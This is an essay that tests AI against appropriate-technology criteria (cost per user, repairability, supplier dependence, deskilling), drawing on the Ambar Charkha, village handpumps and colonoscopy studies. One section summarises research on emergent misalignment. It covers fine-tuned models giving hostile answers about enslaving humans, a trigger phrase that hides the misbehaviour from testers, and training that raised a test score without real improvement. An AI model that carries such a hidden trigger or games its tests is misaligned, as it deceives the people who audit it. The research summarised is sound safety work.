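Besides Kaldor's objection about output per unit of capital, economists had a more basic worry that some small-scale methods waste both capital and labour. They call a technique inefficient if another would give more of one thing without giving less of anything else. As a paper from UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, points out, this rule settles only some cases, because many choices give more of one thing and less of another. If a hand method makes the same cloth as a mill with more labour but less capital, it may be efficient, but if it uses more of both, it makes a country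 that adopts it poorer.

The best-known test case was the Ambar Charkha, an improved hand spinning wheel. Gandhi had promoted spinning as work for villagers who were idle for months each year, but the traditional wheel had only one spindle and spinners earned very little with it. In 1919 his supporters offered a prize for a better wheel. Nobody won until 1949, when the judges chose a design by Ekambarnath, a young man from southern India who had borrowed ideas from mill machinery. The version that khadi (handspun cloth) workers settled on in 1954 had four spindles and produced three to four times as much yarn as the traditional wheel. Its promoters expected a full-time spinner to earn 12 to 16 annas a day instead of about 4, at a time when a farm labourer earned about 12. This wooden machine for the home looked very much like Schumacher's missing £100 technology.

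The Indian economist Amartya Sen examined the spinning wheel in *Choice of Techniques* (1960). Ishii, in *Gandhism in the Age of Globalization*, lists the five measures Sen used: output per worker, value added per unit of output, surplus per unit of output, capital needed per unit of output, and surplus per unit of capital invested. Sen concluded that the wheel "produces a flow of output value less than even its recurring costs".

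To see why this is so damaging, suppose a spinner's yarn sells for 100 rupees a year, the cotton and repairs cost 60, and her wages come to 55. The scheme loses 15 rupees a year. This would be true even if the wheel were free, so a low cost per workplace cannot prevent the loss. Somebody has to cover it with money that then cannot be invested elsewhere. The spinner also has 55 rupees to spend, although her work has added only 40 rupees' worth of goods, which helps to explain why Sen called the programme inflationary.

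According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, Sen criticised choosing techniques by market prices alone, though he thought planners had to respect prices that they could change only at too high a cost. He recalled in an interview with the Dhaka Courier that the hand-spinning lobby was "quite upset" by his analysis.

The movement answered by pointing to employment. If the spinner in the example would otherwise have had no work, society gives up nothing by employing her and gains 40 rupees' worth of goods. The annual loss of 15 rupees is then the price of giving her an income. Schumacher argued more generally that it matters more for everybody to produce something than for a few people to produce a great deal. He accepted that total output might be smaller at first, but expected it to grow once people found that their time was worth something.

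Ishii treats the need for many workers as an advantage in itself. He calculates that Indian mills employed 159 people for every million yards of cloth, while Gandhi's spinners' association, using the older wheels, employed 10,063. A mill worker therefore produced about 63 times as much cloth as a hand worker, so hand workers could earn a living only if somebody paid them more than the market price. Gandhi asked buyers to do this, comparing the duty to support khadi to the duty to support one's aged parents.

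Ishii replies to Sen that Gandhi never wanted a surplus and that it is wrong to judge the wheel by one. This is fair to Gandhi, but it doesn't settle who will pay the spinners in the tenth year. Others in the field wanted more than jobs. Akubue, in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, quotes the economist Frances Stewart, who said the aim was to develop techniques that raise both employment and output. Another UNIDO paper, on cotton cloth, recommends as much employment as possible while still producing a surplus, which the Ambar Charkha, by Sen's account, did not do.

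Stewart also distinguished between two reasons why rich countries drop a method, as Village Earth's *Background Reading* summarises. If they dropped it only because their wages rose, it may still suit a poor country, but if somebody found a better way of doing the job, it may be obsolete everywhere. Hand spinning seems to be obsolete everywhere, even with four spindles.

### The test applied to AI

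For AI, Schumacher's measure becomes the price of the hardware divided by the number of people who can use it at an acceptable speed. With H for the price, N for the number of users and W for a year's local earnings, his limit is

H ÷ N ≤ W

Sen's analysis adds a second condition, that the value of the work each year must exceed the cost of running the system. Running costs include electricity, upkeep and the value of the time people spend correcting mistakes. A clinic might spend ten minutes correcting a machine transcript that would have taken an hour to type. But if a lawyer takes longer to check a small model's contract summaries than to write them, the model fails this condition, as the Ambar Charkha did, even if it was free to obtain. The employment argument does not apply, because people don't run models at home to make work take longer. Someone who keeps a local model that loses money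 needs another reason, such as privacy or independence from a supplier.

The hardware a model needs depends mainly on how many parameters it has. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer must hold all of them in fast memory. Since a byte is eight bits, the space required is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store a finished model at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone can then round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts the memory it needs to a quarter but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop has available. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. Both need more memory for the text they are processing, and that amount grows with the number of people using the model at once.

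Memory also limits speed. In the simplest kind of language model, the computer reads all the parameters for each word or part of a word that it produces. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can go through a 4 GB model about 25 times a second, which produces text faster than most people read. If the laptop had room for a 500 GB model, it would take five seconds for each word or part of a word. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step, which makes them faster, but the machine still has to store every parameter.

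The table uses round prices as assumptions. Memory became much more expensive from late 2025, so a buyer may well pay more.

| Model at 4 bits | Machine | Assumed price | Example of sharing | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 GB | Laptop with 16 GB of memory | $1,000 | 1 person | $1,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, 16 GB | Desktop with a 32 GB graphics card | $5,000 | 10 people in an office | $500 |
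| 1 trillion parameters, 500 GB | Server with eight 80 GB processors | $300,000 | 500 members of a cooperative | $600 |

Someone who earns $40,000 a year could buy either the laptop or the desktop without exceeding Schumacher's limit, and eight people with that income could share the server. At $2,000 a year, one person could still buy the laptop, but three people would have to share the desktop and 150 would have to share the server.

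These averages make the server look easier to get than it is. A district can buy Schumacher's workplaces one at a time, but 150 people who want a server must raise the whole $300,000 before any of them can use it. They also need somebody to look after it. The server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so running it constantly would cost around $13,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Like the jointly owned dung digesters in India, the larger unit may serve poor people better if they can organise its ownership.

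Schumacher replied to Kaldor that advanced equipment in villages stood idle most of the time. Applied to AI, this argument counts against small scale, because the small machine is usually the idle one. A home computer that answers questions for an hour a day is idle for the other 23, while a data centre can use the same chips to serve people in many time zones and handle many requests in one pass through the model's parameters. A subscription at $20 a month, or $240 a year, therefore gives access to a far larger model than $240 of hardware could run.

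Small models don't necessarily save energy. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026) quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. A laptop that draws 50 watts and takes thirty seconds to answer with a small model uses slightly more, about 0.42 watt-hours.

A hosted model costs each user very little because the supplier has bought the equipment. Users can afford the model but can't run it themselves, so it passes only half of the test. If the supplier raises the price, they must pay it or leave, and their past payments have bought them no equipment.

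### How far smaller models trail

An affordable model is of little value if it cannot do the work. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models a home user could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models of all sizes lagged the best models by about three months on average. A year later, the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

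The three-month figure includes models that need a server like the one in the table, so it doesn't show what a laptop owner can run. Even the gaming-card estimate assumes a card that cost around $2,000 at the time. Epoch also warned that developers may tune small models to do well on the standard tests, in which case the gap in ordinary work would be wider.

A lag measured in months can also be misleading, because the difference in capability it represents depends on how fast the field is moving. When progress is rapid, a model six months old may be far weaker than the newest one. This matters to someone who needs the best available help with a difficult proof or a large program, but much less to someone with a fixed task. If a model transcribes a clinic's recordings well enough today, it will do so next year too, however much the leading models improve.

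Bounded tools therefore meet the criterion of scale more clearly than general ones do. Marks and colleagues recommend models that are only as accurate as the job requires, and some jobs don't need a neural network at all. They cite a comparison of text-sorting methods in which simpler techniques were more than 23 times faster, with a 5 per cent loss in performance. They also describe a translation system whose designers spent at least $150,000 on computing time to gain 0.1 of a point on a standard accuracy score.

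Being non-agentic helps much less, because removing a model's ability to act does not reduce its number of parameters. A trillion-parameter model needs the same 500 GB, and so the same machine, whether it recommends a train or books the ticket. An agent does usually cost more to run, since it may call the model dozens of times to finish one task.

### The scale of production

The arithmetic so far covers only running a model, but a model small enough to run on a laptop can still take large resources to train. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, fits on a laptop at 4 bits per weight. Meta reported that training it took 1.46 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, which is about 167 years on a single chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that time would have cost nearly $3 million, before counting staff, data or failed experiments.

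Schumacher took a similar example about cars from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. The Ford Motor Company started in June 1903 with about $28,500 in cash and 125 workers, and its first car reached the market in October. In the 1960s the company spent three and a half years and $59 million preparing one new model, the Mustang. By then it had almost £10,000 of assets per employee, which Schumacher put at about a hundred times the 1903 figure. He concluded that at that level of investment "no creations are possible, only extensions", because only a firm already operating at that level could do anything new.

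A school or a village cooperative can't realistically train a competitive general model from scratch, but it can fine-tune somebody else's, often on a single graphics card. For many local purposes this is enough. It is a modern version of Gadgil's second route to intermediate technology, adapting an advanced technique downwards. But it works only as long as some large organisation keeps training models and giving them away.

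Many small machines can also use a lot of electricity and materials in total. Marks and colleagues argue that models designed for phones and home computers will lead people to buy new devices with more powerful chips, increasing both manufacturing and electricity use. Economists call this a rebound effect. It is plausible, but Marks and colleagues have no estimate of its size for AI, and they admit that people's behaviour makes such effects hard to model. The effect would be weaker where people run a small model on a computer they already own.

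### The convivial AI threshold

Cost per user leaves out whether a community has the electricity and the skills to run what it has bought. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, proposes a threshold that includes both. He builds on Illich's second watershed, which Illich himself could not measure. Garrido Merchán compares an AI system A with a community C and sets three conditions:

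- E(A) ≤ G(C): the system uses no more energy than the community can supply for itself.
- K(A) ≤ U(C): the community's members between them have the knowledge needed to understand, audit and modify the system.
- T_dismantle(A) ≤ T_assembly(C): shutting the system down for good takes no longer than calling an assembly and reaching a decision.

A system must meet all of these conditions to pass the threshold. Anyone applying them would first have to settle several things that the definition leaves open. Garrido Merchán is therefore too generous in saying that the result is "decidable in principle" even where exact measurement is impractical.

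Energy is the easiest part of scale to measure. Anyone with a power meter can find out that a laptop draws 50 watts and a server 10 kilowatts. In a place with five hours of full sun a day, running the server constantly would take about 50 kilowatts of solar panels, with batteries for the night, which a cooperative could plausibly own. But the energy total is much larger if it includes training. At 700 watts per chip, training Llama 3.1 8B took about a million kilowatt-hours, or roughly eleven years of output from the same panels.

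The condition on knowledge is much harder to apply. For Garrido Merchán, a community meets it only if it has every skill the system requires, but someone has to decide which skills those are. If understanding a neural network means being able to explain why it gave a particular answer, every community fails, for the reason Beinsteiner gave. If it means being able to test and fine-tune the model, one competent engineer may be enough for a whole town, though the town would no longer meet the condition if she moved away.

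Garrido Merchán's time condition requires a community to be able to dismantle a system faster than it can debate it, so the condition is easier to meet where debate is slow. A system that takes six months to dismantle would fail in a village that can decide within a week but pass in a city that takes a year. A fixed limit on dismantling time would avoid this, but people would still have to agree on what counts as dismantling. Deleting a model from a server takes minutes, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around the model may need months to manage without it, and nobody can delete the copies that other people have downloaded and might misuse.

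The result also depends on where people draw the boundary of the community. A server that fails the threshold for a village may meet it for the surrounding region, which has more power stations and engineers. Even a region would not contain the whole supply chain, and Garrido Merchán doubts that chip manufacture can yet meet his related condition that supply come from many interchangeable sources. Someone could measure a particular laptop or server against the threshold after choosing the boundary, the skills and the stages of production to include, but two careful people who chose differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

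## Repairability: who can find and fix a fault

A community that can afford and run a machine may still lose it at the first breakdown if nobody nearby can find the fault. The movement's most tested answer is the village handpump, a lever-operated pump for wells and boreholes. Engineers designed some handpumps for villagers to repair, and surveyors have since checked how many still work.

### Village-level operation and maintenance

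Early handpump programmes left repairs to government teams, which were expensive to run and hard for villagers to reach. People also took little care of pumps they thought belonged to the government. In the 1980s the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme promoted village-level operation and maintenance (VLOM) instead. Under VLOM, a village caretaker with little training and a few tools had to be able to service the pump. Factories in the same country had to make it, so that people could get spare parts. It also had to survive hard use and be worth its cost.

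Some planners later added "management" to the name, making it VLOMM. The technical guide *VLOM pumps* explains that a pump still meets the rule if villagers bring in somebody from outside for a difficult repair, as long as the villagers are in charge of it.

The India Mark II, the most widely used handpump in the world, does not meet the rule, so villages that have one rely more on outside mechanics. The Afridev, also common in Africa, meets it. Its designers made it easy to take apart and chose materials that corrode less.

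For years, people in the field quoted a 2009 figure from the Rural Water Supply Network (RWSN) that 36 per cent of handpumps were out of order, based on experts' estimates for 20 African countries. In *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (2019), Foster, Furey and colleagues used surveys and inventories from 38 sub-Saharan countries to estimate that the region had 680,000 handpumps in 2015 and that 175,000 of them, or 26 per cent, did not work. The broken pumps represented an investment of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

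Rates ranged from 11 per cent in Burkina Faso to 58 per cent in Burundi, though the Burundi figure came from only 229 pumps. Foster and colleagues think most of their figures understate the problem. Some surveys counted a pump as working if it gave any water on the day of the visit, and surveyors can miss pumps that people have dismantled or forgotten.

Later figures show no clear improvement. RWSN's *Functionality of water supply handpumps in Cameroon (Central Africa)* (2024) reviewed data from 310 councils and found between 28 and 43 per cent of handpumps out of order, depending on the region. An analysis on allAfrica in March 2026 put the number of broken pumps south of the Sahara at 100,000 or more, out of a total of 500,000 to 1.3 million. Nobody has a good count of the pumps, so the minimum share that are broken could be anything from 8 to 20 per cent. Murray's *Rural Water Point Functionality*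 analysed 1,805 randomly selected water points of several kinds in nine countries and found that 8 per cent of those less than a year old had already stopped working.

### Why repairable pumps stayed broken

A surveyor sees each pump on one day, so the share out of order depends both on how often pumps break and on how long they stay broken. For a pump that breaks down b times a year and waits d weeks for each repair,

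share of time out of order = b × d ÷ 52

One breakdown a year with a four-week wait for repair means 8 per cent downtime. A three-month wait raises that to 25 per cent, close to Foster and colleagues' figure for the whole region. A design that is easy to repair can therefore greatly reduce downtime even if it breaks just as often, but only if somebody repairs it soon.

Breakdowns and long waits seem to have different causes. MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (*Connecting narratives and numbers*, 2026) studied 145 boreholes with handpumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda in 2017 and 2018. Their teams took each pump apart, lowered a camera down the borehole and ran a two-hour pumping test. They also spent two days at each site talking to water users, committees and local leaders. They chose sites to cover the full range from good to bad, so the results do not give a failure rate for any country.

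Of the pump sites with records, a third had no breakdown in the previous year, but about half were out of action for more than four weeks in total. Whether a pump broke down was linked mostly to physical conditions, such as the state of its parts, the depth of the water and how easily water moved through the rock. Long total downtime was linked to the number of people using the pump, the distance to spare parts and the village's ability to raise money.

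Most sites could get spare parts, but the parts were often of poor quality. At the nine sites that MacAllister and colleagues examined most closely, all the pump rods were below the standard diameter. Ask for Water's *Stop the Rot III* (2022) reports studies in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda in which 32 to 90 per cent of samples contained components that did not meet the standard. A caretaker who fits such a part may soon have to repeat the repair, even after following the manual correctly.

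Money was a problem at 68 per cent of the Ugandan sites. Villages with a well-run repair fund had the fewest breakdowns, but villages with a badly run fund had more than those with none. Outside help showed a similar pattern. MacAllister and colleagues suggest that villagers who expect no help may fix small faults quickly themselves, or may not report them. Some of the people responsible for repairs were reluctant to attempt difficult ones because they lacked the equipment, which caused friction with the villages.

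Training mattered most for whether a pump was repaired at all. Pumps that needed work were more likely to get it within the year if someone in the community had the skills.

The best evidence for VLOM comes from Malawi. Every site there had an Afridev, and 67 per cent of the most recent breakdowns lasted less than a week, even though Malawian villages scored worst on social factors such as money and leadership. But Malawi also had a network of trained local mechanics and a lot of help from donors, so the quick repairs can't be credited to the pump alone. The statistical models used only 69 to 100 sites each, relied on villagers' memories of breakdowns, and are better at showing correlation than causation.

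### The Zimbabwe Bush Pump

The Bush Pump is a steel and wood pump that Zimbabwe adopted as a national standard in 1989. Tommy Murgatroyd designed the original in 1933, and some of his first pumps were still working more than fifty years later. In *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump* (2000), Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol called the current "B" type a "fluid object", meaning that its parts, its limits and even what counts as working can vary from place to place. They argued that in difficult places such an object "may well prove to be stronger than one which is firm".

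Villagers made repairs that the manual did not mention. When the leather seal wore out and they had no replacement, they cut one from an old tyre, which worked but did not last as long. Peter Morgan, who developed the B type, found a pump whose lever had lost all its bolts. The villagers had pushed steel bars through the holes instead. On other pumps, the bolts that held the body to its base were missing, and the body stayed in place because it was heavy.

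Morgan also changed the design to suit how people used and maintained the pump. Users ignored loose bolts and caretakers lost the spanners, so he fitted bolts that needed tightening less often. A worn seal was a bigger problem because it sat at the bottom of the borehole in a cylinder wider than the pipe above it, and a skilled team had to lift out the whole pipe to reach it. In a newer version, Morgan made the cylinder narrower and the pipe slightly wider, so that a few villagers could pull the piston up through the pipe. The narrower cylinder lifted less water with each stroke, but de Laet and Mol thought easier repair was worth the loss.

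Some of these changes did not last. The newer version also had lighter rods, which were easier to lift, but by 1998 Morgan reported that people were going back to the heavier ones. He had also given up trying to make the lowest valve removable.

De Laet and Mol recognised that even a repairable pump needed a group of people to take responsibility for it. Without one, they wrote, the spanners vanished, children threw stones down the hole and the pump fell out of use. The government wanted whole villages to own pumps, but groups of about five related families often looked after them better. These groups had trouble paying for a Bush Pump, so some programmes helped them improve their existing wells instead.

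Most of this evidence comes from manuals and from interviews with the pump's makers, health workers and patent experts. De Laet and Mol did not live in the villages, and they admit to being fond of the pump. Foster and colleagues' figures are less favourable, with 28 per cent of 29,986 handpumps out of order in six of Zimbabwe's eight provinces between 2014 and 2017, slightly more than their estimate for the whole region. Most of these were presumably Bush Pumps, since Ask for Water says that is the pump Zimbabweans rely on. Around 2020, during a period of very high inflation, UNICEF reported that 40 per cent of the country's water points were not working on any given day.

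Redfield points out in *Fluid technologies* (2016) that de Laet and Mol had assumed Zimbabwe was successfully building itself up, and that the country's later history was much harder. The Zimbabwe Bush Pump might have done worse still with a less forgiving design, though no survey can settle that. But villagers can improvise a seal from a tyre much more easily than they can improvise thirty metres of steel pipe.

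### Five steps in repairing a model

Illich's readers applied the idea of repair to computers early on. Lee Felsenstein, a pioneer of the personal computer who drew on Illich, wanted technology to be "repairable and usable by ordinary people" (quoted in Quinton and Stefani, *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*).

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to answer staff questions about medicines, and the model keeps giving an old dose for one drug after the official guideline has changed. To repair it, the staff have to notice the fault, find its cause, change something, check whether the change caused other faults, and undo it if it made matters worse. The table shows what they can do at each step with a hosted model, an open-weight model, and a model whose training data and code are also public, such as Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI.

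| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Data and training code also public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Compare answers with the guideline. The supplier may change the model between checks. | Make the same comparison on a copy that stays fixed. | Also see whether the test questions were in the training data. |
| Locate its cause | Vary the question and the instructions. Report the fault to the supplier. | Also record the model's internal activity and compare versions. | Also search the training text for the old dose. |
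| Change the model | Rewrite the instructions or attach the new guideline. Fine-tune only if the supplier offers it. | Also fine-tune the model or edit its parameters. | Also correct the data and train again, with enough money. |
| Check for side effects | Rerun the clinic's own tests. | Also compare internal activity before and after. | Also compare the result with versions saved during training. |
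| Go back | Remove the new instructions. Return to an older model only while the supplier offers it. | Restore the saved copy. | Restore the saved copy, or restart from an earlier stage of training. |

Noticing takes more work than it does with a pump. When a pump breaks, the water stops, but a model with a fault goes on producing fluent answers. If a fault affects a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test questions is

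1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 2 per cent of answers, the clinic has a 64 per cent chance of catching it with 50 test questions and needs about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that the questions resemble the ones staff ask and that somebody knows the right answers.

Faults are easier to find in a non-agentic tool, because a nurse sees the suggested dose before she gives it. An agent that ordered the drug itself might repeat the error many times before anyone looked. But being non-agentic does little to make faults easier to fix, since the model's parameters are just as hard to understand or change.

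The cause of an outdated dose may lie outside the model. The clinic may have attached an old guideline by mistake, or its software may have cut off the end of a long document. Staff can test these possibilities one at a time, even with a hosted model. If the fault is in the model, public training data help somewhat. The institute behind Olmo offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data that match the model's output word for word. A match shows where the old dose appeared, but not that the passage caused the answer. Even if it did, removing the passage from the data does nothing until somebody retrains the model, which would cost millions of dollars for one the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

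A hosted model resembles the old system of government pump teams, except that the supplier can repair it for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. This works well for faults that affect many users or embarrass the supplier, but the supplier has much less reason to fix a model that fails to recognize the spoken names of villages around one clinic.

The VLOMM rule suggests that a fair test of repairability is whether users can choose who does the repairs. Requiring nurses to retrain neural networks would be as unreasonable as requiring every villager to drill boreholes. A clinic with an open-weight model can hire any competent engineer to work on it and dismiss one who does the job badly. If the fault is inside a hosted model, only the supplier can decide how far anyone may change it. Open-weight models therefore pass this test and hosted ones mostly fail, though an open-weight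 model that nobody maintains may stay faulty longer than a hosted one.

### Whether a change stays local

A pump seal cut from a tyre may leak, but it does not damage the pump's lever. The parts of a language model are not separate in this way. The same parameters contribute to answers on many subjects, so training that corrects one answer can alter others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed how far such effects can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such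 answers.

The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users said they needed it for a security class. That model did not turn hostile, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on other subjects only when the prompt contained the phrase, so someone testing it without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

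Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning. None of the strong runs learned the task equally well while behaving better elsewhere, so a repairer probably can't avoid the problem just by adjusting the training settings. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. An engineer with the weights might use this to decide what to test, but users of a hosted model can't because they don't have access to its internal activity.

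A clinic that would never train its model on harmful examples can still damage it with ordinary ones. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The share of dangerous requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. This result is less alarming than Betley and colleagues', since the model had mainly become worse at refusing, but it is closer to the damage an honest repairer might cause.

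Such damage is often easy to undo once somebody has found it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in a model with this kind of broad misalignment by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. It is harder to discover that repairing one fault has created another.

A repair can also fail by being too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but separate audits showed no such improvement. A repairer who tests only the fault she trained on could easily take this for a success. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test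 to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well.

To correct a single wrong fact, such as the old dose, researchers have developed methods that change a small set of parameters directly instead of training on many examples. Early tests of these methods usually gave the model the correct answer up to a given point and checked whether it could supply the next word. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used more realistic conditions, making the models produce whole answers unaided. The average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed badly.

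An edit that succeeds may also fail to update related facts. If the model learns that a country has a new president, it should also change its answer about who the president's spouse is. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of 5,000 edits to check for such changes. The editing methods often failed to make them, and putting the new fact in the prompt instead gave the best scores.

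The clinic should therefore start by attaching the new guideline to each question. This works with any of the three kinds of model, changes no parameters, and is easy to reverse. It doesn't work for every fault, because a model may fail to follow an instruction or lack a skill that no document can supply. If fine-tuning is necessary, engineers can store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and remove it to restore the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, it can affect answers on other subjects.

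Bounded tools are easier to check after a repair. After fine-tuning a speech recogniser on local place names, a clinic can test it on old recordings to see whether it still transcribes other words correctly. The recogniser may get worse at accents or noisy rooms, but the side effects are limited to transcription. Fine-tuning a general model could affect its answers to almost anything a person might ask, including requests for medical advice.

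### Replacement as repair

The cheapest way to fix a faulty model is often to replace it. Replacing a handpump usually means that maintenance has failed, and a donor has to pay for a new pump when a repair would have been enough. But a copy of an open-weight model costs nothing beyond the download, and a newer model may be better at everything the clinic needs. Replacing the model is then more like changing a pump's seal than buying a new pump, as long as the rest of the clinic's system still works with the new one.

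How easily a clinic can switch models depends partly on the interface, the format in which its software sends questions and receives answers. Several common programs for running open-weight models, including llama.cpp and vLLM, accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. A clinic whose software uses that format can often switch models by changing the server address and model name. If the software relies on features that only one supplier offers, the clinic will have to rewrite part of the software first.

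The clinic also has to keep its own data, including its guidelines, its instructions to the model and the corrections staff have made, in files it controls. An adapter trained for the old model will not normally work with a new one, but the clinic can train another adapter on the same examples. If it kept only the old adapter, it would have to collect the examples again.

The third requirement is that the clinic has its own set of tests, because replacing the model can change all its answers at once. Suppose the old model gets 96 of the clinic's 100 test questions right and the new one gets 97. The new model looks better, but its three mistakes may all be on children's doses, which the old model got right and staff had stopped checking. Staff need to check which answers changed as well as the total score. They can't learn this from published scores, because no public test covers the clinic's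 own drugs, patients and habits.

Somebody has to maintain these tests, just as somebody has to keep the spanners for a pump. When a dosing guideline changes, a test that still lists the old dose as correct will reject a model that gives the new one. The work might take a few hours a month and is easy to neglect while everything seems to be going well.

With these preparations, replacing the model counts as repair under this criterion. The staff can find a fault, choose a remedy, check it and return to the old model if necessary. They can do this even if they never learn why the old model got the dose wrong, just as villagers can change a worn seal without knowing why it wore out so quickly. If the new model has the same fault, perhaps because its developers trained it on much of the same text, replacement will not help and the clinic will have to attach the guideline anyway.

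When a supplier decides to replace a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the users have not repaired anything, even if the new model corrects faults they had complained about. Standard interfaces, stored data and private tests would still have helped GPT-4o's users by letting them compare the replacement with other suppliers' models on the day it arrived.

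## Dependence: on suppliers and on skills that fade

Non-dependence, the last of the four criteria, means that people can still meet a need if the tool or its supplier goes away. They can become dependent because they rely on one supplier, because they have stopped practising a skill, or because society has made a kind of technology compulsory. Each kind of dependence needs its own test. For example, a clinic that keeps its own data and tests can replace a faulty model within days, but its nurses may already have forgotten how to work out a dose without one.

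| What people depend on | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | How much money and time would it take to leave? | A firm whose software works with only one company's model |
| A skill they no longer practise | How well do they do the job when the tool is gone? | A nurse who can't work out a dose by hand |
| A compulsory technology (radical monopoly) | Can people still meet the need without that kind of tool? | A Los Angeles resident who has no car |

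Someone can pass one test and fail another. A programmer who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need its developer to keep running it, but she may still forget how to find her own mistakes. The Los Angeles resident hasn't lost any skill and isn't tied to a single car maker, but she can't get to work without a car.

### Leaving a supplier, or a whole kind of tool

Suppose a clinic's booking software relies on one company's model, and switching to another would take a programmer 60 hours over three weeks, costing $3,000 at $50 an hour. If the supplier raises its price by $100 a month, the clinic would need 30 months to recover the cost of switching, so it will probably pay the increase. If the supplier closes the service at one week's notice, the clinic has to manage without it for two weeks. GPT-4o's users had no notice in August 2025, so even people who could switch quickly had their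 work interrupted.

Staff can measure this kind of dependence by running a rival model on last week's requests and recording what breaks and how long it takes to fix. Moving off an open-weight model still takes work, but there is no deadline because the old copy keeps working in the meantime.

One tests for radical monopoly by checking whether ordinary people have an alternative to the whole kind of tool that they can afford and use in time. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, apply Illich's idea to AI that translates sign languages. They think a radical monopoly is very likely where organisations use the software instead of human interpreters rather than alongside them. They also expect hearing people to feel less responsible for learning to sign. Their case is philosophical and does not establish that this has happened, but it suggests a practical check, which is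 whether a deaf patient who rejects the software can still get an interpreter for the same appointment. If she can't, she has no alternative to this kind of tool, even if she can choose between two brands of it.

Quinton and Stefani apply the idea to digital technology as a whole, which they think has gained a radical monopoly over the handling of information. Their claim may be true, but it is too broad to test. It is easier to test whether a person without a smartphone can still check her bank balance or book a doctor's appointment.

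### Doctors without their detection software

Measuring lost skill takes more care. A driver whose map program fails will be slower that day even if the program never weakened her sense of direction, so comparing her results with and without it mostly shows how useful it was. The better comparison is with similar people who never had the tool:

skill loss = unaided score of people who never had the tool − unaided score of people who used it and lost it

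The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides how to respond. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

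*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects objections that other doctors soon published. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may simply have been busier. Doctors also used the software in only some of the later examinations. If they tended to use it on patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would have fallen even if nobody's skill had changed.

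*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

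| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

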